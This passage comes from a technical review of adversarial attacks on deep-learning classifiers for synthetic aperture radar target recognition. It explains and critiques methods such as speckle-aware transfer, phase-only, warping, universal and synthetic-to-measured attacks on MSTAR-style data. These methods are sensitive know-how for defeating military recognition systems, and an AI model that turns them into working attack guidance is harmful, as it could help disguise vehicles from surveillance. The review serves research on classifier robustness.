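where $T_n$ replaces the speckle in the image with a new draw $n$. A pixel change that raises the loss under one pattern and lowers it under the next averages out. A change that helps under most patterns accumulates. The attack also has a target extractor, which, as Ruan and colleagues describe it, keeps the perturbation within the region of the vehicle.

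Wan and colleagues built the same idea into a different attack and measured what the speckle step is worth. At each iteration they transform the image with probability 0.5. They first smooth it with a Lee filter,

$$\hat{s} = \bar{x} + b\,(x - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean brightness and the weight $b$ depends on how much the pixels vary. In uniform grass $b$ is near zero and the filter returns the mean. Around a strong reflector $b$ is near one and the pixel stays as it was. They then multiply the result by fresh noise from an exponential distribution with its tail cut off. (Their printed formula multiplies by the density of that distribution, where the text calls for random noise that follows it. This is presumably a slip.)

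They started from MI-FGSM, which is BIM with momentum, so each step follows a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one. They added two changes to the optimiser and then the speckle step. They tested each of ten networks on adversarial examples made on the other nine, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.06. The table gives the average over the ten networks on MSTAR.

| Attack | Average success on the unseen network |
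|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.4% |
| with a steadier form of momentum | 65.8% |
| with an adaptive, look-ahead optimiser as well | 71.9% |
| with redrawn speckle as well | 77.2% |

The speckle step contributed 5.3 points of a total gain of 22.8, so most of the improvement came from better optimisation that is not specific to radar. Wan and colleagues added the step last, and the table does not show how much it would add to MI-FGSM alone. On FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, the same step raised the average over five networks from 64.5 to 74.0 percent. However, that test used only 86 ships, and more than half of the gain came from one network, AlexNet.

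When Wan and colleagues redrew the speckle more often, attack success rose on unseen networks and fell on the networks used to make the adversarial examples. This would be expected if redrawing keeps the perturbation from fitting features specific to one network. Other random changes to the input might have the same effect, however. Wan and colleagues did not test a non-radar disturbance of the same strength in place of the speckle, so their results can't separate the benefit of modeling speckle from that of randomness.

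The multiplicative model also fits only part of the image, namely surfaces such as grass that have many small reflectors in each cell. The bright points on a tank come mostly from a few dominant structures, and their intensity does not follow an exponential distribution. Multiplying such a point by exponential noise cuts its intensity by more than half about 39 percent of the time, and a repeat flight would not show such drops. If the input is a magnitude image, as it usually is with MSTAR, the appropriate factor is the square root of an exponential variable. That factor has a standard deviation of 0.52 times its mean, compared with 1 for the exponential, so exponential noise makes the speckle vary about twice as much as it should.

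Lemeire and colleagues review a related family of transfer attacks that suppress speckle and target the more robust features in a network's middle layers.

### Concentrating the attack on a few pixels

A vehicle 7 m long and 3 m wide covers about 6 percent of an 88×88-pixel MSTAR chip, and the rest is shadow and clutter. Many attackers therefore confine the perturbation to the vehicle, which should contain the useful information and which an adversary might be able to alter.

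The sparsest attacks change a single pixel. Ruan and colleagues test this on five networks, both with the pixel anywhere in the image and with it restricted to the target. They locate the target with Otsu's method, which chooses the brightness threshold that best splits the pixels into two groups.

| Network | Misclassified with no attack | One pixel, anywhere | One pixel, on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
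| LeNet | 2.8% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| AlexNet | 5.4% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.7% | 35.6% | 8.3% |
| VGG16 | 1.7% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| ResNet50 | 2.4% | 17.5% | 15.3% |

Changing one pixel is a weak attack on most of these networks. Restricting the change to the target cuts the number of successful attacks by about half on average, and by more than three quarters on GoogLeNet. Some drop is inevitable because a search over the whole image also includes the target's pixels. But the drop on GoogLeNet is large enough to suggest that a bright dot on the ground away from the vehicle often changed the classification.

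Kim, Han and colleagues raise a different objection to restricting the perturbation to the target area. If the attacker optimises only that area on a surrogate model, the perturbation may overfit to how the surrogate processes the target and then fail on the real classifier. This concern conflicts with the reason for adding a target extractor to a transfer attack.

*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* describes a more recent sparse attack that optimises the positions and strengths of a few scattering centres inside the target mask. It uses differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidates and recombines the better ones. The limits on strength follow the sensor's dynamic range. The average success rate over ten convolutional and transformer networks was 35.81 percent, well below most figures for attacks on every pixel.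 However, the study also simulated the radar echoes to check that the perturbation survives image formation, which many other studies do not do.

### What happens when two echoes share a pixel

Take again a pixel of magnitude 1 to which a reflector adds an echo of magnitude 0.5. If the two echoes differ in phase by $\psi$, the new magnitude is

$$\left|1 + 0.5\,e^{j\psi}\right| = \sqrt{1.25 + \cos\psi}.$$

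Moving the reflector by $d$ along the line of sight changes $\psi$ by $4\pi d/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 3.12 cm at 9.6 GHz. The table starts from a position where the two echoes are in phase.

| Reflector moved by | Phase difference | Actual magnitude | Sum of the magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0° | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.39 cm | 90° | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 0.52 cm | 120° | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| 0.78 cm | 180° | 0.50 | 1.50 |
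| 1.56 cm | 360° | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Moving the reflector by less than a centimetre changes the pixel from its brightest possible value to its darkest. If the attacker adds a reflector of magnitude 0.5 to a pixel of magnitude 1 without controlling the phase, the pixel's average magnitude over all phases is 1.06, and the reflector darkens it 42 percent of the time. A simulation that adds magnitudes always predicts 1.5.

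Peng and colleagues compute the complex image of a simulated scatterer and add its magnitude to the magnitude image of the vehicle. They justify this in a footnote by the linearity of the Fourier transform, which makes adding images equivalent to adding signals. That equivalence holds for complex images, not for their magnitudes.

Because of the simplification, their simulated attack can brighten pixels but never darken them. In one illustration, they add a scatterer of magnitude 0.18 to a part of the target that is already at full scale, and it nearly vanishes when they clip the result to the permitted range. In a real image, the same scatterer could produce any magnitude from 0.82 to 1.18 before clipping. The simulation therefore leaves out darkening, which would often spoil the attack but which an attacker might also exploit.

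The error from adding magnitudes without accounting for phase depends on where the scatterer lies. On ground with a magnitude of 0.05, an added echo of 0.5 gives between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on phase, so the simple sum of 0.55 is a fair approximation. The error is large on the bright parts of the vehicle. Peng and colleagues start their scatterers at random positions in the target and its shadow. The simple sum is nearly exact in the shadow, but a reflector there returns no echo unless it is tall enough to reach the radar beam.

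Finer coordinates would not rescue the method by themselves. A pixel in their set-up spans about 0.17 m in range, or roughly 11 full turns of phase, so an answer expressed in pixels leaves the phase undetermined. A better simulation would keep both images complex and average over the unknown phase:

$$\max_{\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\Big[L\big(\left|X + e^{j\psi}R(\Theta)\right|,\,y\big)\Big],$$

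where $X$ is the complex image of the vehicle and $R(\Theta)$ the complex response of scatterers with parameters $\Theta$. With several scatterers, each needs its own random phase. This costs little extra computation, and the MSTAR files include the phase. Ruan and colleagues make a broader version of the same complaint: studies apply scattering models to finished SAR images without placing them in the imaging process, and the attacks are therefore only "pseudo-physical".

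### Attacks on networks that read phase

Some classifiers use only the magnitude of each pixel, while others also use its phase. A complex-valued network represents each pixel as a complex number and has complex weights, so each multiplication scales a value and shifts its phase. An ordinary real-valued network can instead receive the real and imaginary parts as separate channels.

With such a network, an attacker can change the phases and leave every magnitude as it was. A pixel $z = a\,e^{j\varphi}$ becomes $a\,e^{j(\varphi+\eta)}$, and the attacker chooses the angle $\eta$ within some limit. With $z = u + jv$, the gradient is

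$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta} = u\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} - v\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u},$$

and from there the attack proceeds as FGSM or PGD would. Displayed as a magnitude image, the result is identical to the original.

*Perturbing the Phase* (2026) compares this phase attack with a magnitude-only attack and an unrestricted attack, on polarimetric SAR images and prostate MRI scans. The phase attack was about as effective as the unrestricted one, and more effective when both used iterative optimisers. The magnitude attack was the weakest. Complex-valued networks were more robust than real-valued ones in some cases.

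The phase attack's advantage over the unrestricted attack needs explaining, because the unrestricted attack can make any phase change too. With the same limit and a perfect search, the phase attack could at best match it. Either the iterative search works better with only one quantity to adjust per pixel, or the limits are not equivalent. Rotating a pixel of magnitude $a$ by $\eta$ moves it by $2a\sin(|\eta|/2)$ in the complex plane, so a rotation of 0.1 radians moves a pixel of magnitude 1 by about 0.1 and one of magnitude 0.05 by only about 0.005. A limit on the angle therefore permits large changes at bright points, which in a radar image are mostly the target.

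The result also may not carry over to MSTAR. A polarimetric radar transmits and receives in several polarisations, and the phase differences between its channels carry information. For example, a surface that reflects a wave once leaves the horizontal and vertical channels roughly in step, while a pair of surfaces that reflects it twice puts them about half a turn apart. Phase is therefore useful to a network that learns from these differences. MSTAR has a single channel, where the phase of a patch of grass is essentially random. Parking a vehicle 0.8 cm farther away would shift all its phases by half a turn with no other visible change, so a sound classifier for such images should give the same answer in both positions.

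Ruan and colleagues' survey lists two earlier attacks on complex SAR images. One trains a complex-valued generative network to produce adversarial examples in the frequency domain. The other optimises a flow field, a map of small displacements that specifies where each pixel comes from, in the same domain. Displacement is natural to describe in the frequency domain because moving an object by $d$ in range changes only the phase of the signal the radar records from it, multiplying the component at frequency $f$ by $e^{-j4\pi f d/c}$.

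### Bending the image

Attacks that displace pixels were used on photographs before they were tried on radar images. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024), an attack based on scattering features, cites both *Spatially transformed adversarial examples*, an early method for photographs, and the frequency-domain flow field. A flow field has two displacements per pixel, or 15,488 numbers for an 88×88 image, and usually needs a smoothness penalty to keep the displacements of neighbouring pixels similar.

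Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, replace the flow field with a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp controlled by a handful of points. The name comes from a thin sheet of metal pinned at certain points, which bends as little as it can everywhere else. They divide the image into a 3×3 grid and put a control point at the centre of each cell. The point $(u,v)$ in the image then maps to new coordinates, each given by a function of the form

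$$g(u,v) = a_1 + a_u u + a_v v + \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,U\big(\|P_i-(u,v)\|\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2\ln r.$$

The first three terms shift, stretch or shear the image as a whole. The sum bends it around the control points $P_i$. Twelve linear equations determine the twelve unknowns for each coordinate, and bicubic interpolation fills in the pixel values of the warped image. The attacker therefore has only 18 numbers to optimise, two for each control point.

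The method, called space-reweighted adversarial warping (SRAW), treats the vehicle and its surroundings differently. The central control point stands for the target and may move only a little. The eight outer points stand for the background and may move farther:

$$\|\xi_{\text{fg}}\| \le r_{\text{fg}}, \qquad \|\xi_{\text{bg}}\| \le r_{\text{bg}}, \qquad r_{\text{fg}} < r_{\text{bg}},$$

where $\xi$ is the displacement of a control point. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the displacements, averages it over several warped copies, adds momentum, takes a step and projects the displacements back inside their limits.

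Small displacements can change the pixel values of a speckled image considerably. If neighbouring pixels have values of 0.1 and 0.3, a shift of half a pixel changes the value by about 0.1, more than three times an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03. The same shift would change almost none of the values in a smooth photograph of sky.

Zhang and colleagues tested SRAW on MSTAR with eight networks, all between 96 and 99.7 percent accurate before the attack. They also tested it on a ResNet defended by adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, and by JPEG compression of the input. The table compares SRAW with some of the eight other attacks in their study. DeCoWa also uses thin-plate splines, but only to bend copies of the image while it optimises an ordinary pixel perturbation. MEFA was the strongest of the other attacks on average. All rates are percentages of correctly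 classified images.

| Attack | Average, eight networks | ResNet, no defence | ResNet, adversarial training | ResNet, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8 | 64.5 | 45.7 | 61.4 |
| PGD | 73.0 | 79.1 | 48.3 | 46.2 |
| DeCoWa | 71.1 | 76.5 | 43.6 | 73.9 |
| MEFA | 74.1 | 78.1 | 50.4 | 40.0 |
| SRAW | 78.6 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |

The JPEG compression defence discards the fine detail where PGD and MEFA put much of their perturbation, but it leaves a smooth warp almost intact. The adversarial training used PGD examples, so it prepared the network for pixel changes but not for warping.

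The lead without defences is less convincing because the baselines look weak. Although these are white-box attacks, MI-FGSM succeeded on only 62 to 82 percent of images, while Wan and colleagues report 100 percent for the same attack on all ten of their networks. The limit of 0.06 used by Wan's group was probably looser, since the image quality figures of Zhang and colleagues imply a typical change of about 0.03. But Ye's group reduced a network's accuracy almost to chance using FGSM with a limit of only about 0.01. On three of the eight networks, FGSM beat PGD, which should do at least as well within the same limit. Poorly tuned baselines would explain this, though unusually resistant networks might too. The comparison also lacks a random warp of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from the optimisation rather than from resampling the speckle.

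Zhang and colleagues call their examples imperceptible, but the highest structural similarity to the original images in their study was 0.57, where identical images score 1. Wan and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.96 for MI-FGSM, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.44 for the same attack. The likely reason is that Wan's formula uses the mean and variance of the whole image, whereas the usual version works in small windows and so is sensitive to changes in the grain. The two studies' claims about stealth can't be compared.

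The paper also claims that SAR classifiers show "negative robustness", meaning that they seem to resist attacks because they rely heavily on the background and little on the scattering from the target. Changing only the target therefore has less effect than expected, and an attack works better if it can alter the background. The direct evidence is that Grad-CAM heat maps, which mark the regions that most influence a network's output, highlight the background more than the target. The explanation fits the one-pixel results, in which attacks confined to the target failed more often.

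The experiments do not isolate the cause, however. When Zhang and colleagues raised either limit, the attack generally succeeded more often and the images became more visibly distorted. A direct test would compare warping only the background with warping only the target, at equal distortion. Zhang and colleagues also split the MSTAR images at random, three quarters for training and one quarter for testing, instead of by depression angle. Nearly identical views of the same vehicle on the same ground can then appear in both sets, which probably rewards a network for memorising the background and may exaggerate the effect they describe.

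An attacker cannot do this by rearranging the scene, because that would mean moving patches of grass and their speckle sideways by a fraction of a metre. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a physical version remains difficult and suggest deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends the radar false echoes, as a possible route. Besides adding new echoes, the jammer would have to cancel the real return from the ground, pixel by pixel and with the correct phase.

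## Can an attacker succeed without access to the model?

Most of the attacks described so far use gradients from the network they fool. An attacker without a copy of that network can query it, attack a surrogate network and rely on the attack transferring, or prepare in advance a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes most networks misclassify most images. Universal perturbations usually come from a surrogate too, so the last two methods are often combined.

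### Querying the model

A query attack replaces the gradient with measurements. If the model returns class probabilities, the attacker can nudge pixel $i$ by a small amount $h$ in each direction and take the difference:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h\,e_i) - L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is an image with a one at pixel $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This takes two queries per pixel, or 15,488 for one gradient of an 88×88 image. Ten steps of PGD would need about 155,000 queries per image. Cheaper versions search over fewer variables. The one-pixel attack is an example, since it needs only the probabilities and looks for one position and one brightness.

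Some models return only a label. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, works even then. The attacker starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, halving the interval until he reaches a point $x'$ on the boundary where the label changes. He then sends $B$ copies of $x'$, each with a small random nudge $u_b$, and estimates the direction away from the true class:

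$$g \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x'+h\,u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is right. A step along $g$ followed by another search towards the original gives an image that is still misclassified but closer to the real one. The attacker repeats this until the difference is small enough.

Radar researchers have done little with query attacks because they doubt that a military operator would answer the queries. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) rule out cloud access because they consider the stakes too high. Without an upload interface, an attacker can submit a query only by putting something in front of the radar, once per pass, and the operator will not report the label. A commercial service that identifies ships in customers' images would be a more plausible victim.

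### What makes a perturbation transfer

Suppose the attacker moves an image a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient $g_s$. If the victim's gradient is $g_v$, its loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_v \approx \epsilon\,\|g_v\|_2\,\cos(g_s, g_v).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space of 7,744 pixels typically have a cosine of about ±0.01, so a perturbation from an unrelated network would have no more effect than random noise. Peng and colleagues found that random changes of up to 16/255 made eleven classifiers err on fewer than 0.2 percent of images on average. A cosine of 0.1 would make the perturbation about ten times as effective as a random one.

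Methods for improving transfer therefore try to remove the parts of the surrogate's gradient that are specific to that network. The speckle attacks do this by drawing new noise at every step. Lemeire and colleagues review several methods from 2023 that instead use information from inside the network.

The first, by Bo Peng's group, is called the Low-Frequency and Feature Bias Iterative Method. The last layers of a network depend heavily on how it draws its class boundaries, so the attacker works on the output $f_l$ of a middle layer $l$ and increases the distance between the features of the original image and those of the altered one. In outline:

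$$\max_{\delta}\ \big\|f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x)\big\|_2, \qquad g \leftarrow W * \nabla_\delta,$$

where $W$ is a Gaussian kernel that blurs the gradient before each step. The blurring comes from an attack on photographs, where it approximates an average over many slightly shifted copies of the image. The method also uses the low-frequency part of the altered image, which should keep the main structure of the target.

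The underlying assumption, that the target's structure has low spatial frequencies and the speckle high ones, is only partly true in a radar image. The radar's bandwidth and aperture set both the size of a speckle grain and the width of the peak from a single strong reflector, so a filter that removes the grain also blurs the bright points on a tank. The filter better preserves the outlines of the tank and its shadow.

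In their Positively Weighted Feature Attack, Chen, Du and colleagues delete random pixels from the image to suppress the speckle, and give positive weights to the features that matter for the classification. In attacks on photographs, such weights usually come from averaging the gradient of the true class's score over many masked copies. Chen, Du and colleagues then maximise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the weighted features before and after the perturbation. The idea is that a feature that survives random deletions can't depend much on any particular grain of speckle. But a strong reflector may also occupy only a few pixels, so a feature that depends on it may lose weight too.

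Lin, Pan and colleagues attacked shallow layers. Early filters respond to edges and texture and tend to be similar across networks, which is a reason to expect attacks on them to transfer. But they are also the most exposed to speckle. Researchers disagree about the depth at which two radar classifiers are most alike, and the answer probably depends on the networks.

### Training against an attenuator

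The transfer method with the most detailed results is the transferable adversarial network, from *TAN* (Meng Du and colleagues, 2023). (A different Du developed Fast C&W.) TAN also uses a one-pass generator, $G$, but trains it alongside an attenuator, $A$, instead of a discriminator. The attenuator tries to undo the attack.

Let $p_y$ be the probability that the surrogate assigns to the true class. For an untargeted attack, the generator minimises

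$$L_G = -\tfrac14\log\big(1-p_y(G(x))\big) - \tfrac14\log\big(1-p_y(A(G(x)))\big) + \tfrac12\|G(x)-x\|_2.$$

The first term rewards an example that fools the surrogate, the second rewards one that still fools it after the attenuator has altered it, and the third keeps the perturbation small. The attenuator minimises

$$L_A = -\tfrac14\log p_y(A(x)) - \tfrac14\log p_y(A(G(x))) + \tfrac12\|A(x)-x\|_2,$$

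so it has to restore the right label on attacked images without ruining clean ones. The generator trains on every batch and the attenuator on every third, because an attenuator that gets too strong would leave the generator unable to improve.

The attenuator easily removes perturbations that rely on fragile quirks of the surrogate, so the generator must find changes that survive a range of distortions. Du's group argued that such changes would also fool other networks. The method doesn't rely on any property of radar, so it could also be applied to photographs.

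They tested it on MSTAR with six networks, using each in turn as the surrogate. The table gives the average accuracy of the other five networks on the adversarial examples, calculated from the published results for each surrogate-target pair. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. VNI-FGSM, a refinement of MI-FGSM that also averages gradients from neighbouring points, was the strongest of the six baselines on average.

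| Surrogate | Victims' accuracy under TAN | Victims' accuracy under VNI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 15.5% | 30.8% |
| MobileNet | 15.3% | 48.4% |
| ResNet50 | 9.9% | 18.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 19.6% | 50.4% |

TAN's lead is largest when the surrogate is one of the two small networks, MobileNet or ShuffleNet. In targeted attacks, victim models assigned the attacker's chosen label to 64 percent of TAN's examples on average, compared with about 33 percent for the best baseline. The success rate would be 10 percent without any attack, because each of the ten classes takes a turn as the target. TAN's generator takes about 2 milliseconds per image, and the baselines take 4 to 109.

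The comparison keeps the total energy of the perturbation roughly equal, with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3.4 for TAN and 3.6 for most baselines, but it doesn't equalize the largest change to a pixel. The baselines spread their changes over the whole image, while TAN's changes cluster on the vehicle, which fills only about 3 percent of a 128×128 chip. If all of the energy fell on the vehicle, the typical change to a pixel there would be about 0.16 of full scale, six times the change if the same energy were spread evenly over the image. Part of TAN's lead may therefore come from larger changes to the vehicle. All six networks were also trained on the same MSTAR images as the generator, so the attacker in this experiment has the victim's training data.

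Targeted transfer is still an active research subject. *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* (2025) uses contrastive learning to make adversarial examples from one source model generalise to unseen models. Contrastive learning in general pulls related examples together in a network's feature space and pushes unrelated ones apart. The paper reports a significant gain in transfer.

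### Confining the change to the target

TAN's perturbation ended up on the vehicle without being forced there, but other attacks restrict it to the vehicle deliberately. *ULAN* (2022), also by Du's group, argues that clutter fills most of a radar image but has little influence on the label, so most of a perturbation spread over the whole chip is wasted. Such a perturbation also fails when the victim crops the image differently and part of the pattern is lost, which the group calls perturbation offset. ULAN combines this restriction with a universal pattern and uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the pixels responsible for it.

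In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, Kim and colleagues measured how transfer depends on which part of the image is perturbed. They made examples on VGG16 with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and tested them on seven other networks. They used SARBake, a public segmentation of the MSTAR images, to separate the target, its shadow and the speckled background. Averaged over the four attacks, perturbing only the target fooled the other networks 4.88 percent of the time, compared with 8.64 percent for the shadow and 33.32 percent for the background. With FGSM and PGD, the success rate was 61 percentage points higher when the attack could change every pixel than when it could change only the target.

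Kim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the surrogate, as they had suspected. Their heat maps for one example are consistent with this, since a change to the target shifted VGG16's attention but hardly affected AlexNet's.

A simpler explanation, the background's larger size, would account for much of the gap. FGSM and PGD had a limit of 8/255 per pixel, so a larger region allows a larger total perturbation. The background covers about 14 times as many pixels as the vehicle, which permits an $\ell_2$ norm nearly four times as large. A fair test would give each region the same total energy. The other two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, hardly transferred even when they could change every pixel. This is unsurprising, because they search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

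The same explanation would reconcile these results with TAN's. TAN had no per-pixel limit and could make large changes on the vehicle, whereas Kim's group allowed only small ones. An attack on the target region may need large changes there to transfer, which would suit an attacker using metal reflectors better than one who edits the image file and wants the changes to go unnoticed.

### One pattern for every image

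A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that works on most images $x_i$:

$$F(x_i+\delta) \neq y_i \ \text{ for most } i, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \text{in practice}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The original algorithm, from 2017, goes through the training images one at a time:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$ and take the first image.
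2. If the network still classifies $x_i + \delta$ correctly, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change $r$ that makes it fail.
3. Replace $\delta$ by $\delta + r$, clip it to the limit and take the next image.
4. Repeat over the whole set until $\delta$ fools the desired share of images.

Later algorithms treat $\delta$ as the only trainable weight in a frozen network. One, DF-UAP, maximises the classification loss over random batches. Another, CosSim-UAP, pushes the network's output for $x+\delta$ away from its output for $x$, so it needs no labels. GD-UAP needs no images at all. The attacker feeds the pattern alone into the network and maximises

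$$\log \prod_{l=1}^{K} \|f_l(\delta)\|_2,$$

where $f_l(\delta)$ is the output of layer $l$. The aim is to excite every layer so strongly that the response to the pattern drowns the response to a real image.

Universal perturbations suit an attacker who can't see the image in advance. Bowen Peng's group combined them with simulated data in *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (2022). The attacker in this study has none of the victim's data and knows only public facts about the radar, such as its frequency, resolution and imaging mode. The attacker also doesn't need to know which vehicles the victim model was trained to recognise.

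The group trained eight surrogate networks on SARSIM, a public set of simulated images made to resemble MSTAR, using ten objects at a depression angle of 17 degrees. SARSIM's makers computed radar echoes from computer models of vehicles with electromagnetic software, added statistical models of grass, roads and receiver noise, traced rays to find the shadows, and focused the result by back projection. The group computed universal patterns on each surrogate and applied them to eight victim networks trained on real MSTAR images. The test set was 1,000 real images that all eight victims classified correctly.

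A single pattern, with a limit of 16/255, fooled the eight victim models on 64.6 percent of images on average. This figure appears to reflect a favourable choice of surrogate and algorithm, which an attacker without access to the victim model could not identify by testing. The original DeepFool-based algorithm failed in this setting, but the others transferred to the real images.

The pattern caused nearly all images of some vehicles to be misclassified but was much less effective on others. The group's explanation is that the pattern activates spurious features which, combined with the image's own features, point to a few dominant labels, so vehicles that truly have those labels stay correctly classified. This would also limit the success of any universal pattern. If a pattern sent every image to one of three labels, and images that truly had those labels stayed correctly classified, it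 could fool the classifier on at most 70 percent of a balanced ten-class set.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack for DNN-Based Models of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, applied the generator and attenuator to universal perturbations, training the pattern to remain effective as the attenuator weakens it.

### When the attacker has only simulated images

In most transfer experiments, the surrogate and the victim are trained on the same MSTAR images. Peng and colleagues call this the measured-to-measured setting and argue that a real attacker would not have these images, since an operator guards them as closely as the model. They propose a synthetic-to-measured setting instead, in which the attacker knows his own vehicles and so can build computer models of them and simulate their radar images. He trains a surrogate on the simulated images, computes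 perturbations from them, and hopes that the perturbations work on real images.

The group used SAMPLE, a dataset from the Air Force Research Laboratory with 1,345 pairs of images. Each pair has a real image and a simulated one of the same vehicle from the same direction. There are ten vehicle types, including the T-72 and the American M1 and M60 tanks, seen over only 70 degrees of azimuth. For each pair the attacker computes the perturbation from the simulated image, and the experimenters add it to the real one:

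$$\delta_i = \mathcal{A}\big(f^{\text{sur}}, x_i^{\text{syn}}, y_i, \epsilon\big), \qquad \text{success if}\quad f^{\text{tar}}\big(x_i^{\text{mea}} + \delta_i\big) \neq y_i.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is any attack algorithm, $f^{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate and $f^{\text{tar}}$ is the victim. The eleven victims, which range from AConvNet to vision transformers, were trained on the real images. The table gives the average success rate against them for six attacks, with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255.

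| Attack | Type | Surrogate trained on real images | Surrogate trained on simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | gradient | 51.9% | 25.0% |
| TI | gradient, blurred | 78.7% | 42.5% |
| CDA | generator | 79.5% | 39.5% |
| BIA | generator, feature-based | 79.0% | 41.1% |
| DF-UAP | universal | 47.5% | 28.2% |
| CosSim-UAP | universal | 48.0% | 25.7% |

Every attack lost between 41 and 52 percent of its success rate. This drop is unsurprising, because the surrogate classified over 99.9 percent of the simulated images correctly but only 66 percent of the real ones.

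These universal attacks did much worse than the 64.6 percent on MSTAR, although both experiments used simulated data and the same limit. The MSTAR figure probably benefits from the choice of a good pattern. The MSTAR victims also faced images from a new depression angle, while the SAMPLE victims faced attacked versions of the same 1,345 real images they had trained on. A network may be harder to fool on images it has memorised. No experiment separates these effects.

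Peng and colleagues then tried to close the gap without using any real data. Ideally the attacker would adjust the surrogate until its gradient on a simulated image pointed the same way as the victim's gradient on the real one, but he has neither the victim nor the real image. Their transferability estimation attack (TEA) uses a substitute. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to each simulated image, $x^{\text{sub}} = x^{\text{syn}} + n$, and treats the result as a stand-in for the real image. He then measures two cosines:

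$$L_{\text{Data}} = \cos\big(\nabla L^{*}(x^{\text{sub}}),\, \nabla L^{*}(x^{\text{syn}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{Model}} = \cos\big(\nabla L^{*}(x^{\text{syn}}),\, \nabla L(x^{\text{syn}})\big).$$

The star marks the modified surrogate. $L_{\text{Data}}$ is high if the gradient hardly changes when the image does. $L_{\text{Model}}$ is high if the modified surrogate's gradient still resembles the original's. This matters because the original surrogate's gradients already agreed slightly with the victims' for most pairs of images, and the attacker wants to keep that agreement.

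The attacker first retrains the surrogate for 20 epochs to classify the simulated images while raising $L_{\text{Data}}$. The attacker then freezes the weights and makes two adjustable changes to the architecture. The first replaces the ReLU functions, which have a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve. The second scales down the residual branches, which run alongside the skip connections. An automatic search tries 50 combinations of these settings and keeps the one with the highest average of the two cosines. Over 100 random settings, this average had a correlation with the actual attack success rate of 0.85 for the original surrogate and 0.94 for the retrained one.

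The next table compares surrogates under plain PGD. The middle column gives the best of up to seven earlier methods for improving a surrogate.

| Surrogate | Simulated images, unmodified | Best earlier method | TEA | Real images, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.0% | 32.1% | 47.4% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 17.6% | 34.6% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 39.0% | 44.6% | 52.7% | 53.4% |

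TEA brings an attacker with simulated images close to one with real images in the last column, but that column is a weak benchmark because it uses plain PGD. With the TI attack, a ResNet-18 trained on real images reached 78.7 percent, and the same network with simulated images and TEA reached 56.2 percent. TEA narrowed the gap from 36 points to 22.

Success rates also vary widely among victims, which the averages don't show. Attacks built on the unmodified ConvNeXt surrogate fooled the ConvNeXt and Swin Transformer victims on 81 to 82 percent of images but ResNet-18 on only 15 percent. It seems to help the attacker when the surrogate and victim share a design, even if their training data differ.

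A surrogate that classifies real images more accurately does not necessarily produce more successful attacks. ConvNeXt had the lowest accuracy of the three on real images, at 46 percent, and the highest attack success before TEA. Peng's group tested this on ResNet-18. Adding noise to the training images raised its accuracy on real images from 66 to 91 percent, but attack success fell from 25 to 18 percent. With TEA, accuracy fell to 47 percent and attack success rose to 45 percent. So an attacker can't choose a surrogate by testing its accuracy on a few captured radar images.

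Adding speckle to the simulated training images, or blurring them, had little effect on TEA, so the group suggested that it depends mainly on an accurate model of the vehicle's scattering structure. Training the surrogate and the victims on different random subsets, each with 70 percent of the data, reduced transfer. TEA also raised the success of a version of the group's scatterer attack against four victims from 26 to 35 percent. Lemeire and colleagues mention another approach to the same gap, a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that diversifies the inputs and features.

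The remaining assumption that most favors the attacker is that he knows where the radar will be, since each perturbation comes from a simulated image with the same viewing direction as the real one. Peng and colleagues suggest that he could work this out from a satellite's orbit or from the direction of an aircraft's signals. He can predict a satellite's position days ahead, but he can find an aircraft's direction only once its radar is transmitting. By then he has time to pick a perturbation from a prepared set but little time to change anything on the ground.

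## How is a perturbation expressed as a set of radar scatterers?

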